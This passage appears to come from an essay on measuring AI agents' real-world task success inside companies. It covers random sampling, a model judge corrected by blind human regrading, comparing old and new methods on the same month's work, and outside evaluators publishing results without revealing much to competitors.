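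The company would then draw a random sample from all the tasks staff gave to agents in a given month. With 400 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. A sample of tasks that staff remember or mention on Slack could be far less accurate, no matter how large it was.

A model judge could grade all 400 tasks, and people could regrade 100 without seeing its grades. Suppose the judge marks 60% of the tasks as successes. The human graders find that one in ten of those was really a failure, and that one in 20 of the tasks the judge marked as failures was really a success. The corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. Publishing both rates would also show whether the judge was becoming more lenient over time.

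A company that has to change its method should apply the old and new versions to the same month's work. If the old one gives 56% and the new one 48%, readers will know that the 8-point drop comes from the method. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison when it replaced its pull request test with Monorepo-Bench.

An outside evaluator could draw the sample and do the human grading inside the company. The published result would be a few percentages and a description of the method, and competitors would learn very little from it about how to train a better model. So Anthropic would have much less reason to redact these figures than to redact the evidence in METR's November assessment.
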